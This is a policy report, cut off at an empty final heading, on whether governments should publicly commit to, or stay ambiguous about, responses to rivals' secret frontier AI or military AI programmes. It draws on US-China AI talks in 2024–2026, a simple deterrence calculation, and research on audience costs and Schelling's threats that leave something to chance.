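# How governments should state their response to rivals' secret frontier AI and military AI programmes

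## What is the choice, and what have governments said so far?

A government that suspects a rival of secretly developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can announce in advance what it would do, or deliberately leave its response unclear. Suppose an intelligence service tells its head of government that a rival state has built a very large computing site in a remote province. Satellite pictures show long windowless halls, cooling plant and a new high-voltage line. No company has announced the site and no ministry will discuss it. The analysts are about 60 per cent confident that engineers there are training an AI model larger than any the rival has made public, but they do not know who will use the model or for what. The head of government must now decide what to do, and much depends on what the country told the rival, a year or two earlier, that it would do in such a case.

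The site is imaginary, but people in Washington already worry about one like it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that many Americans in the field cannot believe China is neglecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. They wonder whether China's talk of practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". The newspaper reported that most insiders take Beijing's guidance to Chinese companies at face value. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China lacks interest in AGI and thinks its laboratories have fallen behind because they lack computing power. An American president who threatened a hidden Chinese programme would not know which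 of these views is right.

China can reverse the argument and say that American companies, which lead the field, are pushing everyone towards the danger by racing.

Both sides worry because of a theory, which the Los Angeles Times calls the prevailing one, that whoever reaches AGI first gains a system that keeps improving itself and leaves competitors behind. When AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work, this is usually called automated AI research. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the state that holds it. A government that waits for proof may wait too long if the theory is right, but acting sooner may risk a war over a data centre if the theory is wrong.

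### Secret training and secret use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. To train one, engineers run a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model over weeks or months. At the frontier, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, wired to work as one machine, and up to hundreds of megawatts of electricity, about what a mid-sized power station produces. It also takes money and engineers who have done it before, and few people have. Sheehan thought that money, as well as chips, limited Chinese firms. He compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with some $20 billion for leading Chinese companies that had gone public.

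All this leaves traces that an analyst can find by following chip shipments, looking for new substations, or noticing that well-known researchers have stopped publishing. Renting computing power in a third country can reduce these traces, and so can distilling a rival's model, which means training a cheaper model on its answers. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In a spring 2026 memo, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", the Los Angeles Times reported. The office did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing these campaigns.

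Secret military use of a known model is much harder to see. An army takes an existing model, perhaps one that anybody can download, and connects it to its targeting software, cyber units or command posts. This work needs some servers, some programmers and the army's own data, but no new power line, so a satellite would not show it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up military decisions and so act faster than its adversaries.

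In this report, a covert programme is AI training or military AI development whose existence, scale or purpose a state hides from its rivals. In the opening case, the rival hides the existence of the site. It could instead declare the site as a commercial data centre and hide only the officers who work there.

### The parts of a statement

Declaratory policy is what a government says in advance about how it would act. It is distinct from the government's secret plans and from what the government eventually does. For example, a government may say it would impose sanctions, secretly plan sabotage, and then do neither.

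A statement of this kind has four parts. The trigger, or red line, is the act that will bring a response, such as training a model above a certain size at an undeclared site. The response can range from a diplomatic protest or a chip embargo to sabotage or bombing. Certainty is how firmly the government commits itself, which differs between "we will", "we may" and "we reserve the right to". The audience may be the whole world, the rival's leaders in a private message, or allies only. A private warning lets both sides back down without embarrassment, but voters and allies who never heard it cannot hold anyone to it.

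A specific commitment is a public statement in which the government names both the trigger and the response. Deliberate ambiguity means leaving the trigger, the response or the will to respond unclear on purpose. Governments can mix the two, since they can draw a line precisely and keep quiet about what happens to those who cross it. Between saying nothing and tying its own hands, a government has roughly these positions open to it:

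| Position | Sample sentence | What the rival still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "We do not comment on intelligence matters." | Everything, including whether anyone has noticed the site |
| General warning | "We would view a secret bid for dominance through AI with the gravest concern." | What counts as such a bid, and what would follow |
| Named trigger | "If a state trains a frontier model at a site it hides from others, we will respond." | What the response would be |
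| Named response | "If a state trains a frontier model at a hidden site, we will end all sales of advanced chips to it." | Whether the government would go through with it |
| Automatic response | "By law, chip sales to a state end thirty days after our intelligence agencies certify that it is training a frontier model at a hidden site." | Whether the agencies will find the site and certify it |

Statements lower in this table are more definite, but not necessarily more severe. For example, the automatic chip embargo in the last row is a milder threat than a general warning from a president who has just moved bombers. Even the automatic embargo depends on someone's judgement, because a person has to certify what is inside the building.

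The purpose of any of these sentences is deterrence, which means discouraging an act before anyone commits it. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country keeps the necessary chips out of a rival's hands. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty beyond the failure of the act, such as sanctions on the whole economy. Some private analysts want governments to rely heavily on deterrence. Under the 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

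A threat that deters a rival in quiet times can frighten it in a crisis. A statement can strengthen or weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. It also matters whether a strike is pre-emptive, meaning it hits a rival thought to be about to strike, or preventive, meaning it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Bombing the computing site in the opening case would be preventive, because a half-trained model poses no immediate threat.

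### The nuclear accord of 2024

Governments have faced hidden weapons programmes before, above all nuclear ones, and the first agreement between the United States and China on AI concerned nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times traces the effort to a 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where the two governments held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers and Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency channel. A large American delegation went to Geneva the next year, but four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed the concern about runaway AI as nearly theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap".

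In November 2024, in Peru, the two countries nevertheless agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newspaper describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The difference matters because command and control includes early-warning analysis and war planning as well as the decision to use the weapons.

The accord contains very little of the four parts of a statement. Each side made a promise about its own forces, but neither named an act by the other that would bring a response. Outsiders can hardly check what software a nuclear command uses. The promise also covers only the use of AI, so a country could keep it while training any AI system in secret.

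### Talks again after Mythos

Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. That changed in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both Washington and Beijing. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this shared alarm led to quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One senior official said the form of a channel was "yet to be determined". After the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported.

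Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details by July. In the same article, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue is how Americans learn where Chinese AI is going, what has failed, and which vulnerabilities the United States might exploit. That benefits a government worried about covert programmes, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say little in the talks.

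Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that formal talks with China on AI governance had almost no support among US policymakers, because they saw AI as a race that one side would win outright. Remler feared a repeat of earlier negotiations in which, in Washington's view, Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won concessions.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

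China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. The Chinese commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports the ministry's later statement that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their countries' lead trade negotiators, would lead the dialogue and that the next session was due before the end of November. The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the published summaries do not connect it with AI.

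Xi's state visit to Washington followed at once. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), states that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which they would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. They would hold the next exchange by November 2026 and set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same but uses "AI" instead of "SI". It lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel "for AI incidents".

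The term a government uses for AI matters. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and on 29 September he signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. The fact sheet presents the new term as agreed by both leaders. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which politely avoids adopting the term. Elsewhere "superintelligence" means a system far beyond human ability, but in American official usage it now covers the whole field. A future American warning about a rival's "secret SI programme" could therefore be unintentionally ambiguous, since it might refer to an attempt to build a machine cleverer than humans or to a ministry's undeclared chatbot.

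The fact sheet also doesn't define "incident", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had made clear what each side would notify the other about. Stan reports that before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats.

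Analysts who spoke to VOA in the weeks after the summit suggested which incidents might warrant a call. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said one trigger might be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into websites in either country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thought that anything touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

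*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"), by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), sets out a Chinese version of the agenda. The account says it spoke to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. The article calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a "major risk" and as a serious loss of control over a model, and then to set rules on which events to report, how fast, and with what information. It also calls for constraints that include what happens when a country fails to report. This last item is closer to a stated response than anything in the official texts, but it is only a commentator's proposal and does not yet specify the penalty.

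None of these proposals covers the opening case, because a government that hides a training site will not report it to its rival. Bessent said the talks might cover threats that both governments face, which Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists as AI agents beyond anyone's control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The channel could still help a little, since a worried government could use it to ask about an unexplained site before acting. Neither side has said that it may be used for that.

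The leaders' remarks set limits on how far the talks could go. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. By contrast, Guo said in Beijing that China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. At the White House, Xi called for AI to be "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

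### November 2026

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) covered Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 11 November. Bessent described the incident channel as something the two countries were still setting up. He expected the dialogue to include an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said there that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account contains nothing about military AI. The next day, however, Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision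 AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

VOA reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Its content therefore rests on Bessent's memory of a conversation, and he gave a broader and a narrower version of it in the same interview. The broader version covers "any military decisions". The narrower one, which The Straits Times also quotes, holds that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would allow an AI system to choose targets once a general had approved the campaign. Liao welcomed the understanding but called for clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, which it lacks. Without them, he warned, commanders under wartime pressure could come to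 rely on the machine's recommendations. The November understanding is a weaker basis for accusing anyone of a violation than the 2024 accord.

Press and official accounts up to 24 November describe no separate meeting for the dialogue's promised November session, and no result from one. IANS, drawing on the Korean agency Yonhap, had interpreted "next exchange" as the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, where AI did come up. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks identify that conversation as the dialogue's second session. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still listed the session as due that month. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the article, was by then proposing a further topic, what developers must do before they release a system.

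Russia appears only marginally in the record. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Anews's account of the declaration does not mention AI.

### No stated response to a covert programme

In these statements, from the accord of November 2024 to the remarks of November 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government said what it would do if it discovered that the other was secretly training frontier AI or building weapons based on it. The search covered both governments' summit texts, Chinese ministry statements, officials' public remarks, and news coverage in English and Chinese. It did not cover military doctrine, legislation, or documents of the United Kingdom, the European Union and NATO, so one of those may contain a published commitment.

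American chip controls are the closest thing to a standing policy. They restrict China's access to chips whether it hides or discloses its training runs, so they give it no particular reason to be open. Beijing has been willing to attach a warning to a named act when trade is at stake. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip limits if the two sides found no resolution, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In the table above, this threat counts as a named trigger with the response left open.

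Neither government has said how it would respond to a covert programme, which puts both in the table's first row. Officials may have weighed a public threat and decided that silence served them better, or they may have no policy at all. A rival trying to predict how they would respond if they discovered its hidden site cannot tell which.

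## How could a specific public commitment deter a secret programme?

The officials planning the hidden site in the opening case have to guess whether the other government will find it and how that government would respond. The other government can try to remove the uncertainty about its response by publicly committing to a specific one. Whether this changes the rival's decision depends on what the rival hopes to gain, what it could lose and how well it can hide the site.

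### The rival's calculation

Suppose a secret programme is worth V to the rival if it succeeds, and costs the rival L if the other government finds it and responds. Let d be the chance of detection, and r the chance that the government responds once it has detected the programme. The rival then suffers the response with probability d × r and gets away with the programme with probability 1 − d × r. On average, going ahead brings it

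(1 − d × r) × V − d × r × L

If abstaining is worth nothing, the rival does better to abstain when this amount is below zero, which happens when

d × r > V / (V + L)

Suppose V is 100 and L is 60, so the threshold is 100/160, or 0.625. Suppose also that the rival puts d, its chance of being found, at 0.7, and puts r at 0.5 because it has heard only vague warnings. Then d × r is 0.35, going ahead is worth 44 on average, and the rival builds the site. If a believable commitment raises r to 0.95, d × r becomes 0.665. Going ahead would then lose the rival 6.4 on average, so it does not build the site.

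In this example, the threat must be very believable to deter the rival. When r, the rival's estimate of the chance that detection would bring a response, is 0.8, the product of r and d is only 0.56 and the rival still builds. It gives up once r passes about 0.89. If d, the chance of detection, is below 0.625, the rival builds even when it is certain that detection would bring a response, so it has good reason to spend money on concealment. The government could instead raise the penalty, L. If r stayed at 0.5, a penalty of about 186 would be enough. But a government has more to lose from bombing a site than from sanctioning its owner, and a rival that knows this may lower its estimate of r.

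A rival that expects a decisive strategic advantage from AI might value the programme (V) at 1,000 rather than 100. The threshold would then rise to 0.94, which no promise can reach while d is 0.7. Even with r at 0.95, the penalty would have to exceed 500 to deter the rival.

The calculation assumes that a rival loses nothing by abstaining, but a rival that suspects others of racing in secret may see abstention as a loss. If that loss is 20, the threshold in the first example rises to 0.75, and with d at 0.7 even a response the rival considered certain would not deter it. A rival that expects punishment whether or not it complies has less reason to comply, so the threat needs to come with an assurance that compliance will not be punished. The formula also assumes that the response removes the whole gain, whereas an embargo might come after the rival has finished training its model. Finally,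 d and r are the rival's own estimates, which may be badly wrong.

### Why a public promise might be believable

A government that threatens to respond may not want to do so when the time comes. American strategists met this problem in 1954, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened general nuclear war in answer to even minor attacks on allies. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's analysis that a president who carried out the threat would be choosing national suicide, so an opponent could reasonably expect him to give up the ally instead. Schelling advised governments to remove their own choice, or at least make retreat very damaging, and to "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". The methods he described included alliance treaties, small garrisons whose deaths would draw in a larger force,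 and automatic retaliation.

In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon built a theory on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and not carrying it out. Risking this damage could show an opponent that the leader means the threat. It could also give the leader an added reason to carry it out.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) later distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him later if he breaks his word, such as making a promise on television. He sinks costs by spending money he cannot recover, whatever he does next. Sunk costs do not make responding any more attractive when the time comes. They can only persuade the rival that the government cares about the issue, because a government that did not care would not have spent the money.

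A second small example shows how large audience costs must be. Suppose responding would do the government 50 units of harm, and leaving the site alone would do it an amount of harm that the rival cannot see and thinks is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The government responds only if leaving the site alone would do more harm than responding, so the rival puts r at 0.5. Now add an audience cost of 45 for doing nothing. The government will respond whenever the harm from leaving the site alone exceeds 5, and r rises to 0.95, the figure at which the rival abstained. An audience cost of 5 would raise r only to 0.55. For the threat to work in this example, voters must impose an audience cost of about 40 on the leader for inaction, which is most of the harm that responding would do.

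Voters must also find out that the rival crossed the line. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded. Secret programmes can keep the public uninformed even in a democracy. A president who receives satellite pictures of a hidden data centre and prefers to do nothing can keep them classified, so that voters don't learn he has broken a promise. A clever rival would therefore worry only about detections that are likely to leak. A law requiring intelligence agencies to report such findings to the legislature would reduce this problem, though legislators might have to keep the reports secret too.

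### Evidence on audience costs

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments inside opinion surveys to provide the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they back down from a threat. In the basic design, respondents are randomly assigned to read about either an imaginary president who stays out of a foreign crisis or one who threatens to use force and then stays out. Both stories end the same way, so any difference in approval is due to the empty threat. Tomz found that the empty threat lowered approval across a wide range of conditions, and that approval fell more when the president escalated further before backing down.

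This shows that audience costs are above zero, but a leader also has to consider how voters would react if he kept his word. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) points out that Tomz had not compared audience costs with the political costs of going to war. In the example above, the outcome depends on the difference between 5 and 45. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger also argued in 2016 that the experiments apply a "double-barreled" treatment. Respondents who read about the empty threat read about both a threat and a retreat, and some may dislike the president for making any threat at all.

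It is also unclear what voters are punishing when a leader backs down. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), one of the researchers describes a study with Nicholas Sambanis in which audiences cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about the nation's reputation. If that is right, voters might not punish a president who has a sensible reason for backing down.

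Historical evidence supports the theory less well. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters cared whether the policy was good, and those who did object to a retreat had usually wanted a hard line from the start. Leaders avoided threats that would bind them, preferring to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them room to explain a retreat afterwards.

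A president could easily make similar excuses over AI. He could say that the site had turned out to be commercial, or that a minor tightening of export rules was the response he had promised.

Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He asked whether the opponent understood that the democratic leader would find it politically hard to back down, and found it "hard to identify any case in which that mechanism played much of a role" (quoted in Quek 2020, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*).

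Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg had tested the 1994 version of the theory and ignored its later development. In several of the crises both sides had ruled out force, so Slantchev would not have expected audience costs in them. Another defence, which Snyder and Borghard attribute to Kenneth Schultz, is that sensible leaders do not make threats they might have to abandon. If so, historians would never observe the largest audience costs, because leaders would avoid the threats that risked them.

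Schultz's point is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test and doesn't show that audience costs are large. The surveys measure how people react when they have nothing at stake, and the historical cases can't show how a crisis would have gone without the threat. Neither kind of evidence supports raising r from 0.5 to 0.95 on the basis of voters' disapproval alone.

### Leaders without voters

Fearon expected democracies to gain most from audience costs. If so, a public threat over a Chinese site would be more useful to Washington than one over an American site would be to Beijing. Later researchers have argued that authoritarian leaders can also face audience costs for backing down. Jessica Weeks, for example, pointed to the domestic elites who can hold such leaders to account. Quek lists half a dozen studies, published between 2008 and 2020, that find audience costs relevant in authoritarian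 countries.

A government may also let its citizens voice hawkish opinions and then have to take them into account. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders may suffer politically for looking weak in front of a hawkish public, but they don't count this as an audience cost, because it would happen even if the leader had made no threat. So if nationalists in China would be furious about a secret American programme anyway, a prior Chinese statement adds little to r. Censors could also keep the discovery out of the news.

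The target also has to understand that the leader would be punished at home for backing down. Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments facing democratic threats do not see these audience costs in the way the theory requires. Duck of Minerva gives the example of North Korea, which kept advancing its nuclear programme while Donald Trump threatened it and faced re-election. An American president could risk real punishment at home and still fail to convince officials in Beijing, who might see the commitment as just another speech.

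### Making an AI promise costly to break

If a government can't rely on voters to punish it for backing down, it can look for other ways to make backing down harmful to itself. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a costly signal as a statement or action that makes the sender lose politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to keep its word. The brief applies Quek's four types of cost to AI. The types differ in whether a government bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the government does.

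Most of their examples concern a government's promises about its own AI, such as public commitments to test models, licensing requirements, or tools to account for the chips in data centres. The same types can also support a threat. The table gives an example of each, with results from experiments that Quek ran on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Respondents read that one country had threatened war over territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

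| Type of cost | When the government pays | Example for a threat against a hidden AI site | Average rating at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge, with allies, to end chip sales | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Money spent on a search for undeclared sites | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | The running costs of a permanent chip-tracking office | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
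| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some by carrying out the threat | A stockpile of materials that the rival may withhold in retaliation | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

The ratings can be compared only within a row, because they differ between rows even at zero cost, where only the wording varied. A low cost did not raise the ratings in the first three rows, but a reducible cost raised them even when it was small. A government that has already stockpiled the goods it would lose in a trade war has made its threat cheaper to carry out, and others can see that. However, the respondents were ordinary Americans reading about countries X and Z, and an intelligence service would have much more evidence than a number.

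Legislation is the most obvious way for a government to tie its own hands. Under an automatic chip embargo like the one in the earlier table, a president who wants to back down has to persuade the legislature to change the law or press the agencies not to certify. Such a law would matter most for an economic response, because voters may do little to hold a president to an economic threat. *Trade Rage* reports a survey experiment in which Americans disapproved of a president who threatened tariffs but generally supported him when he backed down, apparently because they did not want to pay higher prices. That result may not apply to an embargo on chip exports, which would hurt manufacturers rather than shoppers.

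Reiter doubts that governments will bind themselves in this way when war is at stake. Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs, but Reiter argues that they do the opposite, because a leader with tied hands may have to fight the wrong war. He contends that no state has made its threats more credible by letting a computer start a war, not even the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine. But he limits the argument to commitments to go to war, and expects governments to bind themselves more readily where inflexibility is less dangerous. On that reasoning, a legislature might well pass an automatic chip embargo but would be very unlikely to approve an automatic air strike.

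If a government makes its pledge jointly with allies, breaking it would also disappoint foreign partners whose help it will need again. But according to Reiter, every alliance formed after 1945 contains language that lets its members stay out of a war. A joint declaration on covert AI would probably contain a similar escape clause, perhaps one about consultation or national procedures.

Visible preparations can both sink costs and tie hands, as Slantchev argued about military moves. Sending troops to a border costs money, and having them there makes fighting a more attractive option. The equivalent for an embargo might be to publish a list of the firms it would hit and have the licensing office rehearse the cut-off. Preparations for sabotage are harder to display, because a rival that sees the method can fix the vulnerability. In *Statements of Resolve*, McManus found that public statements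 influence adversaries most when the leader has both the military and the domestic political capacity to follow through. Barack Obama's red line over Syrian chemical weapons is the usual example of how military capacity alone may not be enough.

AI also makes it harder to promise a rival that it will be safe if it complies. This reassurance matters because a government that threatens to stop a rival's programme while continuing its own is asking the rival to accept a growing gap in power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its adversaries' survival after gaining a decisive advantage. They think ordinary audience costs would probably be too small, because the gains from breaking the promise could be enormous and other countries might no longer be able to punish it. They also doubt that American voters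 would object if their president broke his word to an adversary and the country benefited. However, Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argue that a public that values consistency should punish broken promises to stay out of a conflict as well as broken threats. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic where the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it, because smaller reassurances may then be enough.

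### Other reasons to be clear

Supporters of clear statements also expect them to prevent misunderstandings. A rival that knows which act would bring sanctions can avoid doing it by mistake, and its diplomats can ask about doubtful cases beforehand. This requires both sides to understand the terms in the same way, and the two governments currently use different names for the technology itself. A threshold based on computing power would be more exact, but it would need regular revision because engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. It would also show a rival how much computing power it could use without facing sanctions.

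Coordination is probably the strongest of these arguments where the response is economic. Nobody can produce advanced chips without machines made by Dutch and Japanese companies, so an American embargo that those companies ignored would leave L much smaller than Washington intended. If the allies agree on the trigger and the penalty beforehand, they don't have to negotiate while the rival finishes its training run. But seeking that agreement creates friction with governments that want different terms. In a related case, CSET warns that American statements about democratic AI could cause a breach with partners who do not share the same principles. A firm promise may also embolden an ally. Snyder and Borghard report Fearon's suggestion that leaders hedge their threats partly because a hawkish ally might take a clear threat as licence to provoke a fight.

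Before a government can publish a specific commitment, its defence ministry, trade officials and legislature have to agree on one. This lets them argue about the costs while conditions are calm, and a rival is more likely to believe a threat that the domestic opposition supports. But they would be agreeing on a response to a hypothetical site, and the real one may be half civilian or belong to a country their own industry depends on. A leader who feels bound by the earlier agreement may then carry out a threat that no longer makes sense, a danger known as the commitment trap.

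## What could a government gain by staying ambiguous?

A government that stays ambiguous can decide how to respond once it knows what it has found. It still hopes to deter rivals, since a rival that cannot foresee the consequences may hold back. How well this works depends largely on what the government has left unclear.

A government can name the trigger but not the response, as described earlier. It can also name the response but leave the trigger vague: "We will end chip sales to any state that takes secret AI development too far." Or it can be ambiguous about its will to respond: "We may end chip sales to any state that trains a frontier model at a hidden site." This last statement makes both the act and the penalty clear, but the rival has to guess whether the government would impose the penalty.

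In divided Berlin, deterrence survived an unclear response better than an unclear trigger. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling notes that nobody had specified what the United States would do if Soviet forces attacked West Berlin. But the trigger was unmistakable because Western troops occupied the western sector, and the Soviets never dared to cross into it. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligation as not requiring force, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected them to.

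### The threat that leaves something to chance

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) gives the best-known defence of leaving it uncertain whether a threat will be carried out. Few people would believe a government's threat to deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor provocation. But a crisis can lead to a war that nobody chose, through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre. A government can therefore credibly threaten to create a risk of war even when it could not credibly threaten to start one.

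Schelling compares threatening a risk of war to rocking a rowing boat with two people in it. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe him. If he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. Threatening a risk is also safer for the person making the threat. If a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the rival goes ahead anyway, the government still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war. The threat also remains credible after a rival defies it, because getting away with it once doesn't make the next attempt safer, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safer.

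Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" requires more than vagueness, because the final decision must lie partly outside the threatener's control. A president who says that he may or may not respond, and will decide calmly when the time comes, does not meet this condition. A government also cannot raise the risk just by announcing that it has risen. It has to do something that makes events harder to control, which a vaguely worded speech about a hidden AI site does not do. Sending warships towards the rival's coast would have that effect, but the government would then share the danger.

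Creating such a risk may not reduce a state's need for military strength either. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war that can turn nuclear by accident. In this model, larger conventional forces affect how long a war lasts as well as the balance of power, and a state that takes the risk of escalation into account may need larger forces.

Ordinary ambiguity about will has a more modest use. A believable "we will" raises r, the rival's estimate of the chance of a response, more than "we may" does. But if nobody would believe "we will", a government loses little by saying "we may" and can back down more easily. In September 1962 the Soviet government warned that an attack on Cuba would be the beginning of "the unleashing of war", but the long, argumentative statement containing the warning left some doubt about what it would do. When President Kennedy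 imposed a naval blockade in October, the Soviet government accused him of piracy and treated the matter as an American quarrel with Cuba. Schelling thought it chose its language to back out of a commitment it had not fully made. A firmer promise in September would have made that harder.

### Keeping the response unclear

In 1954 Secretary of State Dulles argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should not tell an enemy when, where and how it would react, and should keep those choices for itself. For a government worried about a rival's covert AI programme, the main advantage of this ambiguity is that the rival cannot prepare for a particular penalty. A rival that knows the penalty is a chip embargo can stockpile chips before it starts building. If it knows the penalty is sabotage of its power supply, it can install generators. If it doesn't know the penalty, it would have to spend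 more to protect itself against every possibility.

The government can also adjust its response to what it finds. It might choose a quiet protest if a ministry has failed to declare a modest research centre, and sanctions if an army is running a much larger site. Allies can agree that covert training is unacceptable without first settling who would bear the cost of an embargo, though they then have no penalty agreed in advance. A rival may also expect the mildest possible response, particularly if the government has often failed to carry out its threats.

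### Advancing just below the line

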